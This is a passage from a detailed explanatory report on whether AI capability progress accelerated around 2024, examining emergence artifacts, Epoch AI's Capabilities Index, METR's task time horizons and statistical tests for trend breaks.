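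The researchers compared 56 models trained before and after November 2023, about when developers began to describe such practices. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to about half a point after the researchers gave every model the same additional training on relevant tasks. On two other tests, the newer models had no advantage when the researchers measured which answer a model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question, but they led by 11 or 12 points when the same answers were listed as lettered options.

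The practice also moved the point where ability seemed to emerge. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise above chance at roughly 10^22 arithmetic operations of training. After 64,000 practice examples, they began to rise at about 6 × 10^20, around a twentieth as much. A trend line of accuracy against the logarithm of training computation explained 63% of the variation in scores before the practice and 95% after it. Switching to the Brier score, which had removed LaMDA's jumps, did not remove the one on MMLU. That makes sense if small models had not learned the format, since a model that hasn't learned to choose a letter cannot assign high probability to the right one, even if it has learned the relevant history or law.

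A sudden rise in MMLU scores after 2023 could reflect a real gain in answering multiple-choice questions that people could mistake for a gain in knowledge. A finer-grained score would not have exposed that mistake.

### Luck in a single training run

Developers usually train one model of each size, so a jump between two sizes may also depend on chance. A number called the seed determines the model's random starting values and the random order of its training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into those that could do the longer sums and those that mostly could not. The proportion of successful models rose gradually with size.

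Suppose that 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of training runs succeed at four increasing model sizes. For a developer who trains one model at each size, the most likely sequence is failure, failure, success, success. This looks like a threshold between the second and third sizes, even though the success rate rises by the same 20 percentage points at each step.

The two groups stayed distinct when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule had not created them. They also found a real threshold at three layers, where some models could suddenly do the longer sums that no smaller model could. But most runs began to succeed only at larger sizes, so someone with one run per size would probably have put the threshold in the wrong place.

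Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested copies of small language models saved during training, with ten random seeds at each of five sizes. The tasks were simple, such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next. Larger models made the jump earlier on average. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to repeat the sequence, but some smaller ones never did.

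The leap coincided with a change in attention patterns, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. When the researchers transferred the new patterns into the copy saved just before the leap, that copy gained most of the ability. This is better evidence of a real jump than any test score, because it shows what changed. But the models were tiny by current standards, with at most 410 million parameters, and each task was very narrow. A broad benchmark averages over many skills that models learn at different times, so its score can rise smoothly even if each skill appears suddenly.

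The dispute has therefore narrowed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of scoring rule explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers still cannot generally tell which sudden changes in behavior come from changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

### Scoring the same answers again

Anyone who has kept a model's outputs can check a suspicious jump by rescoring the outputs with a finer measure, and can add more questions if the earlier scores were near zero. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a stricter check. The analyst fits a curve to the finer score using only models from before the jump, predicts where the pass-or-fail score should rise sharply, and compares the prediction with what happened.

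| Result | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The finer score rises smoothly, and the jump comes where it predicts | The scoring rule produced the jump. The skill kept its old pace, though the model may have become much more useful. |
| More questions turn the earlier zeros into small, rising scores | The first test was too small to detect an ability that was already there. |
| The finer score is flat and then begins to climb | The scoring rule is not the whole cause. Progress on this test sped up, and the flat stretch gave no warning. |
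| The finer score jumps at the same point | The scoring rule did not create the jump. A new skill, practice with the test format or a lucky training run could have. |

The finer measure has to track the skill in question. Du and colleagues noticed that the Brier score on MMLU improved while models were still guessing. On a question with four options, a model that assigns 100% probability to one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better). A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The error halves even though accuracy stays at chance, so the smooth improvement would also be a measurement artifact.

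If the jump remains, the next step is to give the older and newer models the same practice with the test format and compare them again. Outsiders can do this for models with public weights. Ruling out a lucky training run requires training the model several more times from different random seeds, which is too expensive for the largest models.

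## How joining many benchmarks into one scale can bend a trend

Rescoring old answers can expose a false jump on one test, but no single test can show a trend across many years. The leading models all score near the maximum on older tests such as MMLU, and harder tests hide differences among weaker models because those models all score near the minimum. GPT-2 was far better than the original GPT, yet both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, researchers therefore have to join several tests into one scale, and the trend can bend where one test is joined to another.

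### One scale from many tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. It resembles item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The core is one formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or discrimination. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. Statisticians call such a curve a link function because it links capability to score. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit better should score 73%, and a model two units better should score 88%.

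Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI to show what the slope does. The two benchmarks have the same difficulty, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. So ARC-AGI separates similar models more sharply, but over a narrower range.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of the possible pairings. They left out any model with three scores or fewer, because models scored on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. They then used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores at once. This calculation didn't use release dates or training computation, so the method doesn't force newer models to rank higher.

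The scores alone don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty keeps the gaps between them the same, so the predicted scores don't change. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change them either. The researchers set the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. For the public index, Epoch rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch now uses a different fitting procedure that gives a range of plausible values for each model, but every benchmark still follows the same logistic curve.

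### A steady rise that looks like an acceleration

Suppose ability rises by one unit every year. An older test has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1, and a newer test has a difficulty of 5 and a slope of 1.5. An analyst uses the older test up to year 4 and the newer one after that, and wrongly assumes that both have a slope of 1.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
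| True ability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Score on the older test | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Score on the newer test | 0% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 50% | 82% | 95% |
| Ability on the joined scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5.5 | 7 | 8.5 |

To join the tests, the analyst uses the model from year 4, which took both. The model's ability is 4 on the older test, so the analyst sets the newer test's difficulty to 5.5, which also gives the model an ability of 4. From then on, each real gain of one unit adds 1.5 units on the joined scale. Progress seems to speed up by half after year 4, though only the test has changed.

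The fitted slope, α, is meant to prevent this. On the older test, the models from years 3 and 4 score 73% and 88%, which the formula converts to a gap of one unit. On the newer test they score 5% and 18%, which would be a gap of 1.5 units if the slope were 1. The two models cannot be both distances apart, so the fit gives the newer test a slope of 1.5. The last three values then fall to 5, 6 and 7, and the false acceleration disappears.

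But the correction works only if both tests follow the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching. Suppose scores on the older test climb more steeply near the top than the logistic curve does, so models scoring 73% and 88% are only two-thirds of a unit apart instead of one. On the newer test, a slope of 1.5 would make that gap look like 1.5 × 2/3, or one unit. The tests would then seem equally sharp, so the fit would give both a slope of 1 and the false acceleration would return in full. An older test that flattens near the top would have the opposite effect and make later progress look too slow.

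Ho and colleagues tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the logistic curve explained 86.4%, so the data give little reason to prefer either. The comparison did not test whether one curve suits every benchmark, because both versions applied the same curve to all of them.

### Tests built around the models of the day

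Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the ECI cannot measure how fast capability is growing. On a test with a slope of 1, the index counts a rise from 50% to 73% as equal to a rise from 73% to 88% because of the chosen link function, and nobody has checked the two gains against an independent measure of ability. Similarly, the step from 85 to 100 in IQ equals the step from 130 to 145 only by convention. Educational testers have long had this problem when joining exams for different ages. The same children's learning can seem to speed up or slow down as they go through school, depending on the method used to join the exams.

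Data can sometimes show which curve is right. Chess officials changed their link function because weaker players were beating stronger ones more often than the old curve predicted. But that choice depended on rare upsets, and the comparable AI scores, those near 0% and 100%, are too noisy to show which curve is right.

Lewis's more specific worry is that benchmark designers aim for tasks that separate the models they have, because a test on which every current model scores 0% or 100% is of little use. Archaeologists' trait lists, drawn largely from the European record, had a similar bias. If designers make tests that discriminate more and more sharply, the index needs larger corrections, and any fault in them can bend the trend.

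Using Epoch's public code, Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onward discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as earlier ones. Epoch's fitting procedure at the time mildly penalized extreme values, and without that penalty the ratio was about 2.

The new tests also covered different skills. According to Lewis, most of the many benchmarks that appeared from 2024 onward tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, and reasoning models arrived at about the same time. An index meant to measure general ability may therefore have tilted toward the skills in which the newest models were strongest.

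The list of benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' paper partly supports this. More than half date from 2024 or 2025, and many of those involve repairing software, operating a computer or solving hard mathematics problems. Many of the older ones test common sense or trivia. But the newer group also includes a video test and a story-writing test, and two of the older tests are in mathematics.

A tilt toward one skill in newer tests can bend a trend even when every fitted slope is correct. Suppose that models' knowledge and reasoning both improve by one unit a year until year 4, after which reasoning improves by two units a year and knowledge continues at one. An index that always gives reasoning a fifth of the weight would rise by 1 unit a year until year 4 and by 1.2 after that. If the newer tests gave reasoning four-fifths of the weight, the later rate would be 1.8 instead. The fitted slopes could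 not correct for this, because knowledge and reasoning rose together until year 4 and both sets of tests seemed to separate models equally well. Reasoning did speed up in this example, but the tilt made a modest speed-up in the original mix of skills look large.

### How much of the 2024 bend this could explain

Lewis calls the case for a tilted axis "far from conclusive", because other explanations would fit the same pattern. Benchmarks may really have become sharper, and the fitted slopes may correctly remove the effect. Or the older benchmarks may only seem less sharp. Most of the scores come from fairly recent models, which are near the ceiling on the old tests, and a curve's steepness is hard to estimate from its flat end.

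A rough check suggests that sharper tests alone probably did not produce the whole bend. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had risen by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If the fit had not corrected for sharper tests at all, discrimination 1.5 times as high would have turned a steady 6 points a year into 9, and discrimination twice as high would have turned it into 12, still short of 14. A doubling would be enough, though, to explain the smaller speed-up that Ho and colleagues found, a factor of 1.95. The check is rough because the yearly rates are crude averages and Lewis admits that their cutoff date is arbitrary.

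Epoch AI also built an index from mathematics tests alone, and it accelerated too. A shift from trivia toward mathematics cannot explain that, because the subject never changed. Lewis answers that the index's only test from before 2024 discriminates 30% to 40% less sharply than the later ones, and that the bend looks smaller than the ECI's. That would fit the theory, but Lewis concedes that this may be wishful thinking.

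Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate. Lewis treats the benchmark as a rough control because it is a single test with fairly low discrimination. But the lack of acceleration fits equally well with Epoch's explanation that developers have not trained models for WeirdML's restricted conditions.

Ho and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on the choice of benchmarks. They dropped some benchmarks at random, refitted the scale and repeated this 100 times. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the original 0.55, and 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the benchmark that sets the scale's zero and unit also made little difference. This is good evidence that no small group of benchmarks produced the overall rise, but weaker evidence about the tilt, because dropping benchmarks at random tends to keep the same balance of old and new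 ones, and the check covered the overall rate rather than the bend.

The researchers also checked whether developers had trained their models to do well on particular tests. They compared benchmarks whose results leading developers had published with benchmarks those developers had ignored, using only tests from 2024 or later. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the publicized tests, which is less than three months of progress, and the difference could easily have been chance. Developers therefore do not seem to have inflated the index much by favoring some recent tests over others. But since all the tests were recent, the comparison could not show whether recent tests as a whole favor reasoning.

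The index summarizes most scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, its single number for each model explains about 81% of the variation in scores on average. But some of the exceptions follow a pattern. Claude models tend to do better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. A different mix of tests could therefore change which company appears to be ahead.

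A more direct test would be to refit the index using benchmarks with similar slopes and the same mix of skills before and after 2024. Lewis did not refit it on only the older or only the newer tests, reasoning that the remaining data would probably be too sparse to show a bend even if one had occurred.

The tilt toward reasoning could also be an improvement. Reasoning may be a large part of what people mean by capability, especially now that they give models long tasks in which one step depends on another. If so, an index that moves toward such tasks would follow capability more closely than one still full of trivia questions. The bend would then reflect a real change in what models can do, but it would be a mistake to assume that every other skill sped up as well. Epoch also warns that tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have seen the same acceleration.

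### Claims that survive rescaling

Some statements about progress depend on the scale used to measure it. On an interval scale, such as temperature, equal steps mean equal amounts. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the zero and the unit, but a rise from 20°C to 30°C is still half as large as a rise from 100°C to 120°C. An ordinal scale gives only the order of the models, so anyone can stretch one part and squeeze another as long as no two models change places.

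Epoch AI's *FAQ* treats the ECI as an interval scale. It describes a 10-point gain as, in theory, equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, and a change in slope as a sign of faster or slower progress. Lewis replies that this holds only if every benchmark follows the same curve. If the curves can differ between benchmarks, the scores establish little more than a ranking.

| Claim | On an interval scale | If only the order is known |
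|---|---|---|
| Model B is more capable than model A | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| A model first completed a fixed set of tasks in March | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| Progress became twice as fast | Meaningful | Depends on the scale |
| The step from B to C was bigger than the step from A to B | Meaningful | Depends on the scale |
| C is twice as capable as B | Needs a true zero as well | Depends on the scale |

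The same progress can look steady or explosive depending on the scale. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a straight line on the ECI would be an exponential curve on a graph of time horizons.

The sizes of jumps are just as uncertain. Ho and colleagues' scale puts GPT-4 about 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 about 1 unit above GPT-4. Yet many people found GPT-5 the less impressive advance. Ho and colleagues suggest that the models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made GPT-5 seem like a smaller step, or that the early estimates are unreliable because they rest on few scores. Lewis thinks equal distances on the scale need not match what people would recognize as equal improvements.

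A capability scale can rank models reliably and still give an unreliable rate of progress. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a similar scale to estimate how fast AI is getting cheaper at constant quality. Six of the ten benchmarks linking older models to newer ones showed signs that their questions had leaked into training data. Removing those six barely changed the ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.998 (1 would mean an identical order). But under two of three ways of handling measurement error, it cut the estimated part of the price fall that came from rising capability by about half. Under the third, the estimate changed less, and the difference could have been zero.

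Rescaling doesn't change how models rank, though new data can. In the data behind Epoch AI's first report of the 2024 bend, Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2. By September 2026, after more scores were added, Gemini 3 Pro was a quarter of a point behind. Both gaps were well within the margin of error.

The order of two models is more certain when their scores are far apart, and one such pair bears on the 2024 bend. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, has an ECI of about 143. GPT-4.5, the best non-reasoning model in Epoch's analysis, came out two months later and scores about 138. Their 90% intervals do not overlap. Stretching the scale cannot put GPT-4.5 ahead, so the reasoning models really did move ahead on this mix of tests.

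Whether progress then sped up is harder to establish. Lewis accepts that the ECI measures distance better than an absurdly distorted version of it would. The speedup would be an artifact of the scale only if a point above about 137, where the reasoning models begin, represented less than half as much progress as a point below it. Lewis has not shown a distortion that large, but we can't rule one out from the scores unless all the benchmarks share roughly the same curve.

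## Measuring AI by the length of the tasks it completes

A point on the ECI has no meaning outside the index. METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability in hours of human work, which is easier to interpret. But METR has to estimate those hours from a limited collection of tasks, and the trend can be distorted by a gap in that collection or a place where different sets of tasks were joined.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

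Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the revised version of METR's first paper on time horizons.

1. METR collects tasks of very different lengths, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original suite had 170. Picking out a certain type of file from a list of four takes a person about three seconds, while the longest task takes 30 hours.

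2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. For the original suite, they made over 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would.

3. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

4. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length.

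5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve has this formula:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The symbol σ is the same S-shaped function that the ECI uses. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the chance is 50%. For a model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.7, using logarithms to base 2, the formula gives:

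| Task length | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

Anyone who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time can therefore give it only tasks of 15 minutes or less. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

The 50% success rate is partly an average over tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore depends on which tasks of each length METR included.

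### Estimates of the pace

In the 2025 paper, time horizons ranged from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. They had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in this rate than in any single model's horizon. If the suite's one-hour tasks are unusually easy, all the models that can attempt them look better, and the rate changes little.

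The paper already contained hints of a faster pace, since models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. But Ryan Greenblatt later put that year's figure at about 185 days, which shows that one year of models gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

METR revised the suite in January 2026, and the new version, Time Horizon 1.1, had 228 tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people 8 hours or less, which was too short for models that were improving so quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on METR's original plot as four months, but that figure fits only the recent models. The seven-month figure covers the whole period since 2019, so comparing the two does not show how much changing the suite altered the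 result.

On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published a larger update, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The fast pace has continued, but the drop from 4 months to 3.6 is weak evidence of further acceleration, because it is only a 10% change and the 2025 estimate had a margin of error of about ±19%.

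### When the hard tasks run out

When models can do nearly every task in the suite, their time horizons become very uncertain instead of leveling off as MMLU scores did. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached that point, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The published figure is now 12 hours, probably because METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026. In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that its suite could not reliably measure anything longer.

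A hypothetical suite shows why one task can matter so much. It has 32 tasks, four at each of eight lengths: 15 minutes, 30 minutes, and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours. A model tries each task once. With β fixed at 0.7, the best-fitting horizon is the one at which the formula predicts as many successes as the model had.

| Tasks solved | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| 18 | 4.2 hours |
| 19 | 5.1 hours |
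| 24 | 15 hours |
| 25 | 19 hours |
| 30 | 105 hours |
| 31 | 228 hours |
| 32 | No upper limit |

Solving a 19th task adds about an hour to the model's measured task length, while solving a 31st adds more than 120 hours.

The small number of long tasks made estimates unreliable well before the suite ran out of harder ones. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay from late 2025, points out that the best models that year had horizons between 1 and 4 hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting 1 to 2 hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks lasting 2 to 4 hours, which lowered the whole curve. Those six were mostly cybersecurity contests, and the essay suggests that Anthropic had probably avoided training the model on such material. A developer that did train on it could have gained a much longer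 horizon with little improvement elsewhere.

The obvious remedy, adding longer tasks, is expensive. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers could spare the weeks it would take.

### Does the method guarantee exponential growth?

In the middle of the invented suite, each extra success multiplies the time horizon by roughly 1.2. A model series that solved one more task every month would therefore show exponential growth in its time horizon. The essay makes a similar point with METR's data, recovering the exponential trend from each model's overall accuracy without using information about which tasks the model solved.

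A METR employee replied that other curves also give exponential growth, because task lengths in the suite are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores have risen at a steady rate. METR observed that steady rise in the data, and it could have stopped at any time.

The growth in task length is real on these tasks, but it doesn't show that ability grew exponentially. Lewis notes that if ability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all the progress before it, which few people would accept. A better test for an acceleration is whether the *logarithm* of the horizon began to rise faster, though this test depends on each doubling of task length being about equally hard.

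### The seam between short and long tasks

METR built the original suite from separate collections. One has 66 single-step tasks that take people from 1 to 30 seconds, which METR added because models from before 2023 could do little else. Nearly all the other tasks take from 1 minute to 30 hours. Estimates for the early models therefore depend mostly on one collection and estimates for the later models on another. Kwa and colleagues noticed that success rates drop more sharply between the two collections than the fitted curves predict.

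METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount with every doubling of task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, letting the data determine the relationship instead. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method also predicted results better than METR's on tasks they had left out of the fitting.

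This could produce a false bend in the trend. A model that can do 3-minute tasks is already close to doing 30-minute ones, so with steady improvement the time horizon would grow quickly across that range. According to Lee's figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 had one of 40 minutes in December 2024. Models were therefore crossing that range at about the time the trend appears to bend. Lewis has suggested that the 2024 acceleration in both time horizons and the ECI could be a shared measurement artifact.

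The timing doesn't fit that explanation, though. Growth should speed up while models cross an easy stretch and slow down afterward. Instead, the published horizons doubled about every 6.3 months from GPT-4 to o1, then about every 3.4 months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, when all the horizons were above 30 minutes. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was only 5 hours, the bottom of its interval, the later doubling time was about 4.8 months.

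Nguyen and Fithian's results also count against the seam as the explanation. Their method estimates time horizons, but it also gives each model an ability score that accounts for the easy stretch. After rescaling, those scores were almost identical to METR's published estimates. METR's straight-line assumption had in effect smoothed over the irregularity, so the published trend follows estimated ability better than more accurate time horizons would. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth.

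With the short tasks left out, the original version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that growth from 2023 to 2025 matched the rate since 2019 to within 11%. The revised version found it about 20% faster. Either result suggests that the short tasks did not create the overall growth. But nobody can measure models from before 2023 without those tasks, so this test cannot compare growth before and after 2023 on the same footing. Epoch AI partly avoided the problem by looking for a bend in the trend using only data from 2023 onward, after GPT-4 had passed the one-minute mark, and still found one.

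The seam therefore probably distorted the horizons of some models from 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't explain well why the faster pace has lasted since then. Ability scores and the ECI both assume an S-shaped curve, so they could still share a fault, such as the tilted axis that Lewis proposed.

The much longer tasks in the November update may have created a new break in the difficulty scale. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising with task length at the same rate beyond 30 hours. If it levels off, steady progress would look like an acceleration, and if it rises more steeply, the graph could hide a real acceleration.

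### Errors in the human times

Task length is a less exact measure than it sounds. For 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had no valid human timings and used an expert's estimate. The measured length also depends on who does the task. When Kwa and colleagues tried tasks from METR's own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

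*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such errors could affect the results. An error as large as the usual difference between two people could make every time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting the attempts on which people failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same.

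An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR's stronger programmers had worked on the harder tasks. If they did, they would have finished sooner than typical programmers, so the hard tasks would look too short, and time horizons would really be growing faster than the published trend.

### Tasks that need judgment

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Developers can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts automatically. This is much harder for work such as choosing a research direction, where success may take months to recognize. A faster rise on checkable tasks could therefore reflect a change in training that helps programming far more than other work.

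The November update tested this with AI research tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI reported a similar gap between METR's original tasks and work that OpenAI employees assign. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart far exceed the task lengths measured inside AI companies.

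These results show that models are worse at judgment than at programming, but both abilities could be improving at the same pace. The 2025 paper offers some support for that. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier half of the tasks but improved at a similar rate on both halves. However, even the messy tasks had automatic scoring, so the comparison doesn't show whether models improve as quickly on tasks for which nobody can write a scoring program. METR has since found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

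Models are also getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated the best attempts of a year ago "clearly below the bar" and rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This is real progress, though evidently not enough to produce an evaluation that METR's staff would use. But two verbal grades cannot show whether progress sped up, and Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

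## Statistical tests for a break in a capability trend

A bend in a graph can look obvious and still be due to chance. To test whether a bend is real, statisticians usually fit both a straight line and a line that bends once, then check whether the bend improves the fit by more than chance would.

### Finding the breakpoint

A line that bends once has this formula:

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − T)

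Here t is time and T is the breakpoint. The last term is zero before T, so the score rises by b per year until T and by b + c per year afterward. The two parts meet at T, so the line can change slope but cannot jump.

A computer finds T by trying many dates. For each date, it finds the a, b and c that minimize the total squared gap between the line and the points, and it keeps the date with the smallest total. When Epoch AI first reported the 2024 bend in the ECI, it tried 5,000 dates on the 17 record-setting models. It skipped dates near either end, where a bend would depend on one or two models. The best-fitting date was April 8, 2024. For METR's time horizons, Epoch put the break in October 2024, with a smaller speed-up of 40%.

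The bent line can never fit worse than the straight one, because it becomes a straight line when c is zero. It almost always fits better, because random errors rarely fall evenly around a line. Suppose ability rises by exactly 2 units per period and each reading is off by at most 1 unit:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ability | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 24 |
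| Reading | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 18 | 21 | not yet taken |
| Best straight line | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 24 |
| Best bent line | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 27 |

The straight line is the right one, although it misses four of the six readings. A line that bends at period 3.5 passes through all six, and its slope triples from 1 unit per period to 3.

One safeguard is to charge each curve for every number the computer was free to choose. The straight line has two such numbers and the bent line has four. Two common versions are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), and a lower value is better on both:

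AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

In these formulas, n is the number of data points, k is the number of fitted parameters, and RSS is the sum of the squared gaps between the data and the fitted line. With 17 points, the bent line's penalty is 4 higher than the straight line's on AIC and nearly 6 higher on BIC. Epoch's bent line still had the lower, and therefore better, score on both measures, with 43.6 against 48.8 on AIC and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC. The BIC result means, roughly, that the data are 5.7 times as probable if the trend bent. Epoch also randomly resampled the data 2,000 times, and the bent line scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC.

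That is moderate evidence, and probably a little weaker than it looks. The penalty counts the breakpoint as one ordinary free number, but choosing the best of 5,000 dates lets the line fit random errors more closely than one ordinary number would. With very few points, the penalty can fail completely. In the invented example, the bent line's RSS is zero, so it would win under any penalty of this kind.

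### False alarms in simulated histories

Ho and colleagues measured how often a test like this goes wrong by running it on simulated histories, where they knew the true capability trend. In a typical history, 600 models appeared over ten years, and each took a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. Capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, with random noise, until it sped up at the start of 2027. Benchmarks got harder at a steady rate throughout. They rebuilt the capability scale from the scores alone, fitted a bent line to the frontier, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope rose by more than a set factor.

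With moderate noise, the test detected a doubling of the pace, which is also METR's main estimate for Anthropic, within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration mattered surprisingly little, as the test detected a fourfold or eightfold increase in pace at most slightly sooner than a doubling.

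Ho and colleagues then simulated histories with no acceleration. The test raised an alarm in 38% of them on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. The quick detection and the frequent false alarms probably have the same cause, since a test that reacts to two or three months of new models has little data for estimating the new slope. They call their method ad hoc and recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. The chance that a particular alarm is false also depends on how often real accelerations happen, so it is not the same as the 38% rate.

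On real data, the same procedure found a break in spring 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. This was just below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set, but the difference is unimportant. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the break moved to mid-2024.

A ratio of 1.95 from a test with this false-alarm rate would not be convincing on its own. The simulations may also understate that rate, because random noise was their only source of false alarms. They did not include benchmarks that grew sharper or shifted toward the newest models' strengths, which Lewis suspects happened. Such changes would bend the trend no matter how many models there were.

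### Predicting models the curve has not seen

A stricter safeguard is to hold back the later data when fitting the lines. In the invented example, the bent line predicts 27 for period 8 and the straight line predicts 24, so a single reading within 1 unit of the true value would show that the bend is false.

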